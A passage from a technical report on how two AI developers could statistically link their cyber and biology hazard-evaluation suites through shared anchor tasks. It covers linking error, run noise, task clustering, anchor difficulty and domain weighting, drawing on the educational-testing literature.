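For A and B, the 12 tasks therefore need to be enough to average out each task's peculiarities and to represent both suites. Their share of each suite, exactly 20 percent of one and 24 percent of the other, matters little.

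If the anchors are otherwise similar, going from 12 to 20 reduces the linking error by about 23 percent, while dropping to 4 increases it by 73 percent. Extra anchors also reduce the effect of a single bad one. Suppose one anchor favours A's models by 2 logits, perhaps because a solution was in their training data. With 4 anchors, that anchor shifts the linking constant by 0.5 logits, which is the entire tolerance. With 12 the shift is 0.17 logits, and with 20 it is 0.1.

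The studies of human exams suggest that 12 anchors are reasonable for a single link. Hills and colleagues found that ten were enough, and Yang and Houang got results with 12 that were close to those with 20 or 30. But if A and B wanted separate links for cyber and biology, they might have only six anchors for each, one more than the five that failed.

These studies all used real or simulated people, usually at least 50 per group. None measured how much hazard tasks favour one AI developer's models over another's, which largely determines how many anchors A and B need. If the typical task favours one side by 0.2 logits, 12 anchors are more than enough, but at 2 logits even 20 are too few, although they satisfy both versions of the rule.

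## Calculating the number of anchors from linking error

A and B can calculate how many anchors they need if they can estimate how strongly individual tasks tend to favour one side's models.

### The basic formula

Suppose for now that both developers run every anchor so many times that chance in the runs no longer matters. Each anchor then gives its own estimate of the linking constant. For anchor i, the estimate is

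dᵢ = c + eᵢ

where c is the true linking constant and eᵢ is the developer-by-task interaction in logits, positive for tasks that favour B's models and negative for tasks that favour A's. Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of e over all the tasks that could have served as anchors.

A and B average the estimates from m anchors. The average of m independent quantities has a variance of τ²/m, so

linking error = τ / √m

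*Linking Error in the 2PL Model* (Robitzsch, 2023) derives the same expression for the Rasch model. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the half-width of the 95 percent confidence interval. A and B want this half-width to be at most 0.5 logits.

Robitzsch shows that unequal weights increase the linking error, even when they favor the anchors with the most precise results. If anchor i has weight wᵢ, the error becomes τ√(Σwᵢ²) / Σwᵢ, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. If four of twelve anchors count three times as much as the rest, the linking error is about the same as with nine equally weighted anchors.

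### Linking error in the PISA surveys

PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, used this formula for years. Its 2003 survey reused 28 of the 138 reading questions from 2000. *The Computation of Equating Errors in International Surveys in Education* (Monseur and Berezner, 2007) lists the difficulty of each question in both years. The changes in difficulty had a standard deviation of 0.22 logits, so the linking error was 0.22/√28, or 0.041 logits. That is 3.75 points on the PISA scale, which has a standard deviation of 100.

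A difference of a few points matters in PISA because, until 2018, the average across OECD member countries never changed by more than four points in mathematics or five in reading between consecutive surveys, according to the OECD.

*Estimating linking error in PIRLS* (Martin, Mullis and colleagues, 2012) gives values for other PISA links. The reading and science links between the 2000, 2003 and 2006 surveys used 22 to 28 questions and had errors of 3.11 to 5.30 points. The mathematics link from 2003 to 2006 used 48 questions and had an error of 1.38 points. The extra questions explain only part of this difference. Going from 28 questions to 48 should reduce the error by about a quarter, but the mathematics error is less than half the smallest reading or science error. The mathematics questions must also have changed less in relative difficulty, or depended less on one another.

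Ignoring linking error can change a survey's conclusion. Monseur and Berezner cite Sheehan and Mislevy's (1988) study of American reading scores, in which nine-year-olds' average fell by about three standard errors if the analysts ignored linking error and by only one if they included it. Linking accounted for roughly 90 percent of the error variance because the survey had tested so many children that the other errors were small.

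Monseur and Berezner also criticise PISA for using a single linking error for every country. The 2003 calculation pooled all countries, so it measured how much questions had become easier or harder over time, but not whether a question was unusually easy for students in one country. Such country-specific differences are much closer to the problem A and B face. One reading question was about 1.5 logits easier for Australian students than its international difficulty implied. In Greece, the questions on one passage were on average a logit easier than internationally, and removing that passage changed the country's average by almost 16 points.

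Monseur and Berezner calculated a separate linking error for each country, and the results ranged from 6.4 points for Iceland to 19.9 for Mexico. Japan's reading average had fallen by 24 points between 2000 and 2003, and PISA had reported the drop as highly significant. With a linking error of 13.85 points, it was no longer significant. The pooled figure of 0.22 logits therefore probably underestimates the interaction between two AI developers.

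PISA changed how it calculates linking error in 2015. The OECD's *PISA 2015 Technical Report* (2017) explains that the old formula works only with the Rasch model, whereas PISA was adopting a model in which questions can also differ in slope. The old formula also did not directly account for questions that behave differently in different countries. The new method scores the same students twice, once with the original estimates for the questions and once with estimates from a larger dataset. Each country's average shifts a little between the two, and the linking error is the spread of those shifts across countries.

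The new method does not answer A and B's question. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) found that it reflects different kinds of uncertainty from the old method rather than generalising it. It also needs many countries, and A and B are only two developers. Martin and colleagues used a similar rescoring method for PIRLS, another international reading survey, and found a small linking error with 49 shared questions. That result doesn't measure how far a different 49 questions would have moved the scores.

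Robitzsch has since extended the old formula to the model with slopes, so it also applies more widely than the OECD thought. In that model, an extra error can arise if tasks differ between groups in slope as well as difficulty, but only when the anchors' average difficulty doesn't match the group's average ability.

### Adding the noise of finite runs

A and B can't run each task an unlimited number of times, so chance in the runs adds to the error. If a model's true success rate on a task is p, the success rate it achieves in k runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Near p, a small change in the success rate changes the logit by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the variance by the square of that factor gives the variance of the logit:

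run noise = 1 / (k p(1 − p))

With ten runs at a success rate of 50 percent, this is 1/(10 × 0.25), or 0.40. At a success rate of 10 percent, it is nearly three times as large. The formula is an approximation and is less reliable with few runs or a success rate close to 0 or 100 percent.

Suppose each developer runs four models ten times on every anchor, and all eight models succeed about half the time. Averaging over four models reduces the noise on each side to 0.10. The comparison between A and B has noise from both sides, so the total is 0.20. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 0.8 logits and is the same for all four of a developer's models, the variance per anchor is

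0.8² + 0.20 = 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84

and the half-width with m anchors is 1.96 × √(0.84/m). Extra runs reduce only the 0.20, since they leave the interaction as it is.

| Runs per model on each anchor | Variance per anchor | Half-width with 12 anchors | Anchors needed for ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | ±0.58 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.84 | ±0.52 | 13 |
| 20 | 0.74 | ±0.49 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.66 | ±0.46 | 11 |
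| Unlimited | 0.64 | ±0.45 | 10 |

With ten runs per model on each anchor, twelve anchors leave the linking error slightly above the tolerance. A and B could add a thirteenth anchor, for a total of 1,040 runs across the eight models, or keep twelve and run each model 15 times on each anchor, for a total of 1,440. With nine anchors, the error would exceed the tolerance no matter how many runs they added.

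Extra runs help more with some kinds of task than with others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates the variation between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. NIST's online summary, *New Report*, compares two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83 percent, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. Models were more consistent from attempt to attempt on the table questions, but their success varied more from one table question to another. Extra runs would therefore help more with the logic questions, and extra questions would help more with the tables. But A and B can't estimate their interaction from such figures, because variation between questions includes ordinary differences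 in difficulty, which cancel out when both developers run the same task.

### Thirteen anchors or sixteen

The figure of 13 assumes that A and B already know the variance per anchor. In practice they have to estimate it from the spread of their own results, so the interval should be wider. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which depends on the number of anchors. For 12 anchors it is 2.20, so the half-width grows from 0.52 to 0.58. To bring it down to 0.5, A and B need 16 anchors.

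With 16 anchors, the interval still has about a 40 percent chance of being wider than the planned ±0.5, because the results may vary more across anchors than expected. With 19 anchors, the chance falls to about 20 percent.

All these figures depend on the assumed interaction of 0.8 logits, and A and B have no earlier link that could provide a better value. An interaction of that size would raise a success rate from 50 percent to 69 percent on a task that favours one side, and about a third of tasks would have an interaction at least that large in either direction. Interactions in human tests seem to be smaller. Monseur and Berezner's linking errors for individual countries correspond very roughly to interactions of 0.2 to 0.6 logits per reading passage, and Robitzsch's simulations use values in the same range. But schools in different countries teach reading in broadly similar ways, while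 two AI developers may train their models on very different material. The next table therefore also shows a smaller and a larger interaction, still with four models a side and ten runs each.

| Standard deviation of the interaction | Half-width with 12 anchors | Anchors needed for ±0.5 | Anchors needed with the t-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 logits | ±0.34 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 logits | ±0.52 | 13 | 16 |
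| 1.2 logits | ±0.72 | 26 | 28 |

Doubling the interaction from 0.4 to 0.8 logits almost doubles the number of anchors needed, and an interaction of 1.2 requires 28, more than half of B's suite, while going from ten runs to a hundred reduces the number needed by only two. A small pilot to measure the interaction could therefore be more useful to A and B than many extra runs.

### Tasks that share an environment

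The formula assumes that each anchor's interaction is independent of the others. This often isn't true of hazard tasks, because realistic test environments are expensive to build, so developers tend to set several tasks in the same one. If B's models have trouble with the operating system on a simulated server, they will have trouble with every task on that server.

PISA has the same problem with reading passages. The 28 questions it reused in 2003 belonged to only eight passages, and questions on the same passage tended to become easier or harder together. Monseur and Berezner split the variance of the changes into 0.0232 between passages and 0.0264 within them. A passage's share of the variance averages out only over the number of passages, so the linking error is

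√(0.0232/8 + 0.0264/28) = 0.062 logits

which is half as large again as the 0.041 that PISA reported. Martin and colleagues note that PISA changed its formula in 2006 to allow for this.

Suppose A and B's twelve anchors come from three environments with four tasks in each, and that the interactions of two tasks in the same environment have a correlation of 0.5, about the same as for the PISA passages. For clusters of n tasks with correlation ρ, the variance from the interaction is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Here that is 1 + 3 × 0.5, or 2.5. The variance of the linking constant becomes

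(0.64 × 2.5 + 0.20) / 12 = 0.15

and the half-width is 1.96 × √0.15, or 0.76 logits. The twelve tasks are worth between five and six independent anchors.

Adding tasks to the same three environments would help very little. Even with unlimited tasks, the half-width would stay above 0.64 because there would still be only three environments. With four tasks per environment, A and B would need seven environments and 28 tasks to reach ±0.5. Spreading the original twelve tasks over six environments, two in each, would reduce the half-width to 0.61 without adding runs, but someone would have to build the additional environments.

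The correction for estimating the spread is also much larger with clusters. A and B would have to estimate how much environments vary using only three of them, so the multiplier from the t-distribution would be 4.30. The half-width would be 1.67 logits, which is too wide for any of the uses A and B have in mind.

The steps of a long attack on a single simulated network are an extreme case of dependence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated network for practice attacks (a cyber range) on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. These shouldn't be counted as 32 anchors, because the steps come in order and a model that gets stuck at step 10 may never attempt the remaining 22. We learn nothing new about its ability from its failure on steps it never attempted.

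Even if an evaluator let models start from any step, all 32 steps would share one network and one set of tools. With a correlation of 0.5 between steps, they would be worth about two independent anchors, and adding more steps could not raise the total above two. It is safer to treat the whole range as one anchor, scored either by whether the model completes the attack or by how far it gets. Monseur and Berezner point out that a link based on a single item probably has a large error, and that there is no way to estimate how large.

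### Estimating the error from the results

After the runs, A and B can estimate the linking error by leaving out one anchor at a time and recalculating the linking constant, a method called the jackknife. In the earlier invented example, the constant is −0.53 with all three anchors, −0.57 without anchor 1, −0.36 without anchor 2, and −0.64 without anchor 3. A and B add up the squared differences between the last three values and −0.53, multiply the sum by (m − 1)/m, and take the square root, which gives a linking error of 0.17 logits.

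For a plain average, the jackknife standard error is exactly the standard deviation of the individual estimates divided by √m. The jackknife is more useful for linking methods that have no simple error formula, and for clustered tasks, where the analyst leaves out a whole cluster each time. Monseur and Berezner tested the jackknife on simulated exams with 50 questions in ten clusters. On average, its estimate was within about 5 percent of the actual error.

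*Linking Error Estimation in Stocking–Lord Linking* (Robitzsch, 2024) recommends a slightly larger multiplier, m/(m − 1), because it gave more reliable confidence intervals. It increases the estimate by 9 percent with twelve anchors and by 50 percent with three, from 0.17 to 0.25.

Both figures are too small for the three-anchor example. Because each developer ran only one model, 20 times per anchor, run noise alone should have given the three estimates a standard deviation of about 0.70. The actual standard deviation was 0.29, so the estimates agreed unusually well by luck. Run noise alone gives the constant a half-width of 0.79 logits, so B's model, which appeared to be 0.53 logits behind A's, could well be ahead.

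Usually the risk is instead that an analyst counts run noise twice. The spread between anchors already includes run noise, so estimating the linking error from that spread and then adding a separate allowance for run noise makes the total too large. In the case with twelve independent anchors and four models a side, the half-width would be 0.58 instead of 0.52. Robitzsch's correction subtracts the expected noise from the linking error before the two are added, and in his simulations this gave more accurate confidence intervals than the uncorrected total. His method is for characteristic curve linking, but the same reasoning applies to a plain average.

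A and B need the correction to estimate the size of the interaction, and therefore how many anchors their next link will require. For a confidence interval around a plain average, the raw spread is enough. Subtracting 0.20 from an observed variance of 0.84 leaves 0.64, and its square root gives an interaction of 0.8 logits. When the subtraction gives a negative number, as it does for the three-anchor example, Robitzsch sets the linking error to zero. With so few anchors, a zero is no evidence that the interaction is small. Even with twelve independent anchors, an estimate of 0.8 would be compatible with values from about 0.5 to 1.5 logits.

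### When the anchors count as a sample

So far the calculation has treated the anchors as a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, which isn't always appropriate. If A and B only wanted to know whose models did better on these twelve tasks, the interaction would not be an error, because B's advantage on tasks that suit its models would be part of what they wanted to measure. Run noise would be the only source of uncertainty, and the half-width would be 0.25 logits instead of 0.52.

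Keller and colleagues make the same distinction for AI benchmarks. They call a model's performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST lets evaluators choose which to report, and asks them to state their choice.

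Monseur and Berezner discuss a compromise in which the anchors come from a limited pool of N tasks. This multiplies the linking error by √((N − m)/(N − 1)). For PISA's 28 questions out of 138, the correction reduces the error by about 10 percent. If a survey reuses all its questions, as PISA did with its 2003 reading questions in 2006, the linking error falls to zero. Monseur and Berezner reject the correction because a reading survey is meant to show how well students read, not just how they did on one set of questions.

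That argument is even stronger for hazard tests. An attacker won't choose targets from A's suite, and a release decision depends on what a model could do in attacks that nobody has written as a task. A and B should therefore keep the interaction in their error. The smaller figure would be right only for a narrow question, such as whether one model beat another on the anchors.

This calculation assumes that the anchors are drawn at random from all possible attacks, but developers would probably share the tasks they felt safe sending to a competitor. If A wrote most of those tasks while testing its own models, they might all slightly favour A's models, or all favour B's. The average interaction would then not be zero, and the resulting constant advantage can't be distinguished from higher ability. It doesn't increase the spread between anchors, so neither the formula nor the jackknife can detect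 it, and adding more anchors from the same source wouldn't change it. A and B can reduce the risk by each listing more tasks than they need and drawing equal numbers of anchors at random from the two lists.

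## Choosing the difficulty of the anchors: mini-test or midi-test

Once A and B have each listed candidate tasks, they have to decide how hard the anchors should be. The traditional advice in educational testing is to build a mini-test, an anchor set that copies both the content of the full test and its spread of difficulty. If a tenth of the exam's questions are very hard, a tenth of the anchors should be too. *The Effect of Mini and Midi Anchor Tests on Test Equating* (Akın Arıkan and Gelbal, 2018) reports that Angoff argued for mini-tests in 1971 and that many later authors agreed.

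In *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, Sinharay and Holland (2006) agreed that an anchor should match the full test's content but questioned whether it needs the same spread of difficulty. They proposed the midi-test, which keeps the full test's content and average difficulty but has a narrower spread. In their comparisons, anchors with a narrower spread seemed to do as well as a mini-test on both bias and random error. Sinharay and Holland (2007) made the case again in a journal article, *Is It Necessary to Make Anchor Tests Mini-Versions*.

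A midi-test is also easier to build. Akın Arıkan and Gelbal note that question banks contain few very easy or very hard questions, so a developer who has to match the full spread of difficulty may include poor questions or distort the content. The hardest hazard tasks are probably also the most expensive to build and the ones developers are least comfortable sending to a competitor.

### Why medium difficulty helps

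The case for midi-tests began with the correlation between anchor scores and total scores, which many equating methods depend on. Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *The Correlation Between the Scores of a Test and an Anchor Test*, found that anchors with a narrow spread of difficulty consistently correlated more highly with total scores than mini-tests did. Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues (2012), in *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, then showed mathematically that anchors of medium difficulty maximise this correlation under several statistical models.

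In the Rasch model, a small rise in ability changes the success rate most on a question of medium difficulty. The information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at a 50 percent success rate and 0.105 two logits away, so one question of medium difficulty gives about as much information as 2.4 questions that are two logits easier or harder.

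Trierweiler, Lewis and Smith (2016) dispute that midi-tests raise the correlation. In *Further Study of the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating*, they point out that the correlation depends on how closely the anchors and the full test measure the same ability and on how reliable the anchor scores are. They calculated that a midi-test does not generally maximise it and recommended keeping mini-tests. Sinharay (2017), in *On the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating*, replied that midi-tests did as well as mini-tests in most of the realistic situations that Trierweiler et al. had considered.

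### Who won in the comparisons

The correlation is only a means to an accurate link, so studies that measured equating error directly are better evidence. *The Effects of Different Types of Anchor Tests on Observed Score Equating* (Liu, Sinharay and colleagues, 2009) compared the two designs on real test data. The midi-test was generally more accurate, with a few exceptions, and the paper recommended it unless accuracy at the top and bottom of the score scale was a primary concern. *Test Score Equating Using a Mini-Version Anchor and a Midi Anchor* (2011), by the same researchers, repeated the comparison in a case study of the SAT. According to Akın Arıkan and Gelbal, the SAT research favoured the midi-test overall, but the two designs gave equal results when the groups of test takers were similar in ability.

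In *Equating With Miditests Using IRT*, Fitzpatrick and Skorupski (2016) simulated tests with internal anchors and tried four equating methods. They varied the average and spread of ability in one group, and found that midi-tests did about as well as mini-tests in most conditions. Sinharay counts this among the studies in which midi-tests led to better equating, which is a stronger result than Fitzpatrick and Skorupski claim.

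Akın Arıkan and Gelbal's own simulation is closest to A and B's situation because it uses the Rasch model. Each test had 50 questions, including 10 anchors. The anchors' difficulties had a standard deviation of 1 logit in the mini-test, the same as the rest of the test, and 0.5 logits in the midi-test. The researchers compared the two designs in 18 conditions, with 250 to 2,000 simulated test takers per group. The table shows typical errors in one condition, with 500 test takers in each of two groups of similar ability.

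| What the anchors estimate | Error with mini-test | Error with midi-test |
|---|---|---|
| Shift between the scales (logits) | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| Stretch between the scales (ratio) | 0.052 | 0.097 |
| Equated score (points out of 50) | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The midi-test gave more accurate equated scores in 17 of the 18 conditions, but never by more than about 0.05 points. It estimated the shift, which corresponds to A and B's linking constant, more accurately in eight conditions, equally well in seven and less accurately in three. The two designs never differed on the shift by more than 0.015 logits, which is trivial next to a tolerance of ±0.5. The mini-test was clearly better only at estimating the stretch, meaning how much longer a unit is on one scale than on the other.

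In *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features*, Laukaityte and Wiberg (2024) studied three equating methods that don't use the Rasch model or related models. In their simulation, a wider spread of anchor difficulty increased bias and random error.

Sinharay or Holland co-wrote many of the favourable studies, but other researchers' simulations mostly agree. So a narrow spread of anchor difficulty does no harm in most exams, and sometimes helps a little. But the exceptions matter more to A and B than to an exam board, because a danger threshold may well lie near the top of the scale.

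### Floor and ceiling effects

The original argument for midi-tests does not apply to A and B's Rasch link, because the link does not use the correlation between anchor scores and total scores. Medium difficulty still helps, because the factor p(1 − p) also determines the run noise. The table shows what happens as a task gets easier for a model. The figures are the same as a task gets harder, with failures in place of successes.

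| Gap between ability and difficulty | Success rate | Run noise with k runs | Chance that all ten runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 4/k | 0.2% |
| 1 logit | 73% | 5.1/k | 4% |
| 2 logits | 88% | 9.5/k | 28% |
| 3 logits | 95% | 22/k | 62% |
| 4 logits | 98% | 57/k | 83% |

When a model's ability is four logits from a task's difficulty, a developer needs 14 times as many runs to get the same precision as when the two match. Usually every run succeeds (a ceiling effect) or every run fails (a floor effect), and the result shows only that the model is well above or well below the task's difficulty. Fitting the Rasch model to all the runs at once avoids the infinite logits that make a plain average unusable, but it gives such a task almost no weight. If four of twelve anchor tasks are like this, the full set gives little more precision than the other eight alone.

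Floor effects are common on difficult security tasks. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave eleven AI agents 250 software projects with hidden vulnerabilities to find and repair. Each agent attempted each task four times. A Rasch model fitted to the results put 66 tasks above the ability of the strongest agent, with a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78. Twenty tasks went unsolved in every attempt. If these tasks were a hazard suite, a mini-test of 12 anchors would include about three of the 66, and probably one that no agent had solved.

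Ceiling effects also occur. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent on one benchmark of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

A model can also score zero on a task because a safety filter blocked its attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues counted blocked attempts as failures. If B's filters block an anchor that A's let through, the task will look impossibly hard for B's models, however capable they are.

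### Medium for whose models?

A midi-test has the same average difficulty as the test it represents, but A and B each have their own suite. By the crude estimate from the first example, A's tasks are about 1.3 logits harder than B's on average, so no anchor set can match both averages. Anchors halfway between the two would be at about −0.3 on A's scale. On these anchors, A's model would succeed on about 57 percent of runs and B's on about 44 percent, which is close to ideal for both.

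A task can still be far from medium difficulty for one developer's model when the two models' average scores are close. On CWE-bench, the average scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed by only three percentage points. But Claude solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude never did. Chance explains part of this, since a model that solves a task 20 percent of the time will fail four attempts in a row 41 percent of the time.

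An average success rate can hide the problem. A task that A's models always solve and B's models never solve has an average of 50 percent, so it looks like a perfect anchor, but it has no finite logit for either developer's models. Wang and colleagues avoid this mistake in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, their method for building an adjustable test of language models. They keep a task only if at least one of nine reference models passes it between 20 and 80 percent of the time. In their example, this rule rejects a task that eight models always pass and one never does, even though its average of 89 percent looks acceptable.

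That rule isn't strict enough for A and B, because a task could be medium for one of A's models and impossible for all of B's. Keeping only tasks on which both sides succeed between 20 and 80 percent of the time would fix this but bias the link. Suppose A's models are 2 logits ahead of B's, the candidate tasks are spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, and the developer-by-task interaction has a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. Tasks on which A's lead is unusually large are the most likely to be too easy for A or too hard for B, so this filter removes them more often. Among the remaining tasks, A's average lead is only about 1.4 logits. The error of 0.6 logits is larger than the tolerance, and adding anchors chosen in the same way would not reduce it.

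A and B can avoid most of this bias by judging difficulty with other companies' publicly released models, whose results are much less likely to depend on whether a task favours A or B. A and B should then keep the anchors they chose, even if a few turn out to be too easy or too hard for one side.

### Stretched scales

The Rasch model assumes that the two scales differ only by a shift, but one scale may also be stretched relative to the other. The CWE-bench results suggest how this could happen. GPT-6 Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts, had mixed results on 44 and never solved 68. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 132, 66 and 52. GPT-6 Astra was more often consistently right or consistently wrong, so its success rates, converted to logits, would tend to spread the same tasks over a wider range of difficulty. (Larger peculiarities on individual tasks could produce the same pattern.)

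If A and B don't notice a stretch, the link will be accurate near the anchors' average difficulty and less accurate further from it. With a stretch of 20 percent, the error is 0.2 logits for a model one logit from that average and 0.4 logits for one two logits away. A's danger threshold is at 1 logit, about 1.3 logits above the centre of a midi-test centred at −0.3, so the error there would be about 0.25 logits, half the tolerance. This growth in error may also be why Liu and colleagues made an exception for the top and bottom of the score scale.

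To detect a stretch, A and B need to compare results on easy and hard anchors, and a midi-test contains few of either. Laukaityte and Wiberg found a related problem. Errors were large at high scores when only weaker groups answered the anchors, and at low scores when only stronger groups did. Likewise, if models fail every hard task, their results give A and B little basis for a link at the hard end.

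### When models outgrow the anchors

AI models improve quickly, so an anchor set of medium difficulty won't stay medium for long. At the rate of progress estimated in *BRIDGE*, the best models gain about 1.7 logits a year. If a model solves half of the anchors in a narrow difficulty band today, its successor would solve about 85 percent next year and 97 percent the year after. By then the run noise would be eight times as large as it is today.

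Wang and colleagues have to assume that their nine reference models cover the ability range of the models they will test. An exam board rarely has to worry about this, because next year's students are about as able as this year's. If a new AI model falls outside the reference models' range, a search program writes tasks that the new model passes about half the time, and the researchers place the tasks on the existing scale by running the reference models on them. This becomes difficult when the new model is far ahead, because the reference models will fail almost every task hard enough for it. It is better to add harder tasks while current models can still solve some of them.

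### Why a good short test can be a poor link

Researchers have already built very short tests for AI models by selecting the most informative questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models to eight benchmarks, which measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. (Item response theory is the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model.) They found three underlying abilities and built a 25-question test for each. On models not used to choose the questions, rankings from the short tests correlated with rankings from the full set at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random sets of the same size.

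A high correlation doesn't show that 25 well-chosen tasks are enough to link A's and B's suites, because it can stay high when the linking constant is badly wrong, as in Johanson's simulation. In a pool of 192 models, ranging from very small ones to the largest available, moving half a dozen of B's models up by half a logit would hardly change the correlation between rankings.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also didn't need a link, because all their models were tested on the same benchmarks and they could compare each short test with the full set directly. A and B haven't both run the same full set, and they want to use the anchors to estimate how A's models would do on tasks that only B has.

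Choosing the questions that look most informative also selects some that look that way by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 questions that seemed to separate strong from weak models most sharply. In the other half, those questions kept only 28 percent of their apparent sharpness on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. After the researchers changed the fitting method to restrain extreme values, the figures rose to 68 and 76 percent. They caution that they have not shown that the same questions will remain informative for future models.

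### Several narrow bands

A and B could use anchors from a few narrow bands of difficulty instead of choosing between a mini-test and a midi-test. Spagliardi and colleagues try something similar in one of their methods for shortening safety benchmarks. They divide the questions into four levels of difficulty and take the most informative question from each level in turn.

The next table compares three sets of 12 anchors, again assuming an interaction of 0.8 logits and four models a side with ten runs each. The anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits in the mini-test and 0.75 in the midi-test. The third set has four anchors at the centre, four 1.5 logits easier and four 1.5 logits harder. Noisier anchors count for less in the average. The columns give the half-width of the link when all the models are 0, 2 or 4 logits from the centre of the anchors' difficulty.

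| Anchor set | At the centre | 2 logits away | 4 logits away | Standard error of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midi-test | ±0.53 | ±0.61 | ±1.00 | 37% |
| Mini-test | ±0.56 | ±0.63 | ±0.92 | 22% |
| Three bands | ±0.54 | ±0.62 | ±0.93 | 23% |

The spread of difficulty hardly affects the error in the linking constant, because most of that error comes from the interaction, which is the same size in all three sets. Where the anchors are centred matters much more. At the *BRIDGE* rate of progress, models would be 2 logits past the centre in a little over a year and 4 logits past it in less than two and a half years. No set of 12 anchors can reliably detect a stretch of 20 percent, but three bands measure it about as well as a mini-test and much better than a midi-test.

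A midi-test is a reasonable choice for a single comparison of current models if the models are reasonably close together and the danger threshold is within about a logit of the anchors' average difficulty. Leading developers' models may be that close, since the strongest and weakest groups of agents in CWE-bench were only about 1.5 logits apart. If the threshold is further away, or A and B want to reuse the anchors next year, they should use bands. A mini-test makes sense mainly when they can't estimate difficulty in advance, because a random draw from the suites will roughly match the suites' spread of difficulty.

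A and B have a threshold at 1 logit and expect their models to improve, so they would do best with three bands of anchors, for example four near each of −1, 0.5 and 2 logits on A's scale.

| Difficulty of the band | A's present model | B's present model | A model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 73% | 62% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 26% | 62% |
| 2 | 12% | 7% | 27% |

The hardest band helps little in comparing today's models, but it will be useful as their successors approach the threshold. When the easiest band is no longer informative, A and B can retire it and add one at 3.5 logits. The two remaining bands would then link the new results to the old ones.

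## Dividing the anchors among hazard domains when suites weight them differently

Mini-tests and midi-tests both copy the content of the full test. Content representativeness is how closely the anchors' mix of domains and task types matches the suite's. A and B can't build one anchor set that matches both suites, because A's suite is two thirds cyber and B's is 70 percent biology. Between these two mixes, moving the anchors closer to A's moves them further from B's.

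The mismatch doesn't matter if A's models are ahead of B's by the same amount in every domain. But suppose A's models lead by 1.0 logit in cyber and trail by 0.5 in biology (these figures are invented, like the suites). The lead that A and B measure then depends on which anchors they share, even without random error.

| Mix of anchors | A's lead in logits |
|---|---|
| All cyber | 1.0 |
| Two thirds cyber, as in A's suite | 0.5 |
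| Half cyber, half biology | 0.25 |
| 30 percent cyber, as in B's suite | −0.05 |
| All biology | −0.5 |

A's models are half a logit ahead on a suite weighted like A's and very slightly behind on one weighted like B's. Both results are correct, so no single anchor set can represent both suites.

### A bias that more anchors do not remove

Suppose A and B share only cyber tasks, perhaps because they consider biology tasks too sensitive to share. The interaction of 0.8 logits now describes how much tasks vary within a domain, and each developer again runs four models ten times on every anchor. With 12 anchors, the 95 percent interval for A's lead is 1.0 ± 0.52. With 48 anchors, it narrows to ±0.26, or 0.74 to 1.26. The lead on A's whole suite is 0.5, so the extra anchors only make A and B more confident in a wrong figure. They can't detect the error from the spread between the anchors either,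 because none of the anchors are biology tasks.

With two domains, the bias is

bias = (cyber share of anchors − cyber share of suite) × (lead in cyber − lead in biology)

With all-cyber anchors, the bias is (1 − 0.67) × 1.5, or 0.5 logits, for A's suite and (1 − 0.3) × 1.5, or 1.05 logits, for B's. With an even split, the estimate is 0.25 logits too low for A's suite and 0.30 too high for B's. The bias disappears if the anchors have the same domain weights as the suite or if A's lead is the same in both domains. It does not depend on the number of anchors.

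Fixing the mix in advance also reduces chance error. To estimate the lead on A's suite, A and B should draw eight anchors at random from the cyber tasks and four from the biology tasks. If they drew 12 tasks without regard to domain, the mix would vary by chance, and the half-width would grow from 0.52 to 0.65. With a fixed mix, they should measure the spread between anchors within each domain. Otherwise the gap between the domains will make the error look larger than it is.

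### Why studies of exams disagree about content

Klein and Jarjoura (1985) studied an exam with six tightly defined content areas and found that the right mix of content among the anchors improved accuracy more than adding anchors did, according to *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints* (Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker, 2015). Cook and Petersen (1987), in *Problems Related to the Use of Conventional and Item Response Theory Equating*, similarly found that anchors that covered the content poorly caused serious problems, especially when the two groups of test takers differed considerably in the level and spread of their ability, as summarised in *Mixed-Format Test Equating* (Cao, 2008).

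Yang (1997), in *The Effects of Content Homogeneity and Equating Method*, used an exam for professionals in training, covering 23 content areas. Yang drew questions from it in four ways to produce four tests whose anchors represented the content to different degrees. Each test had two forms, taken by groups that were not randomly formed. All the equating methods Yang tried were more accurate when the anchors were more representative, but the anchor sets also differed in length, which may explain part of the improvement.

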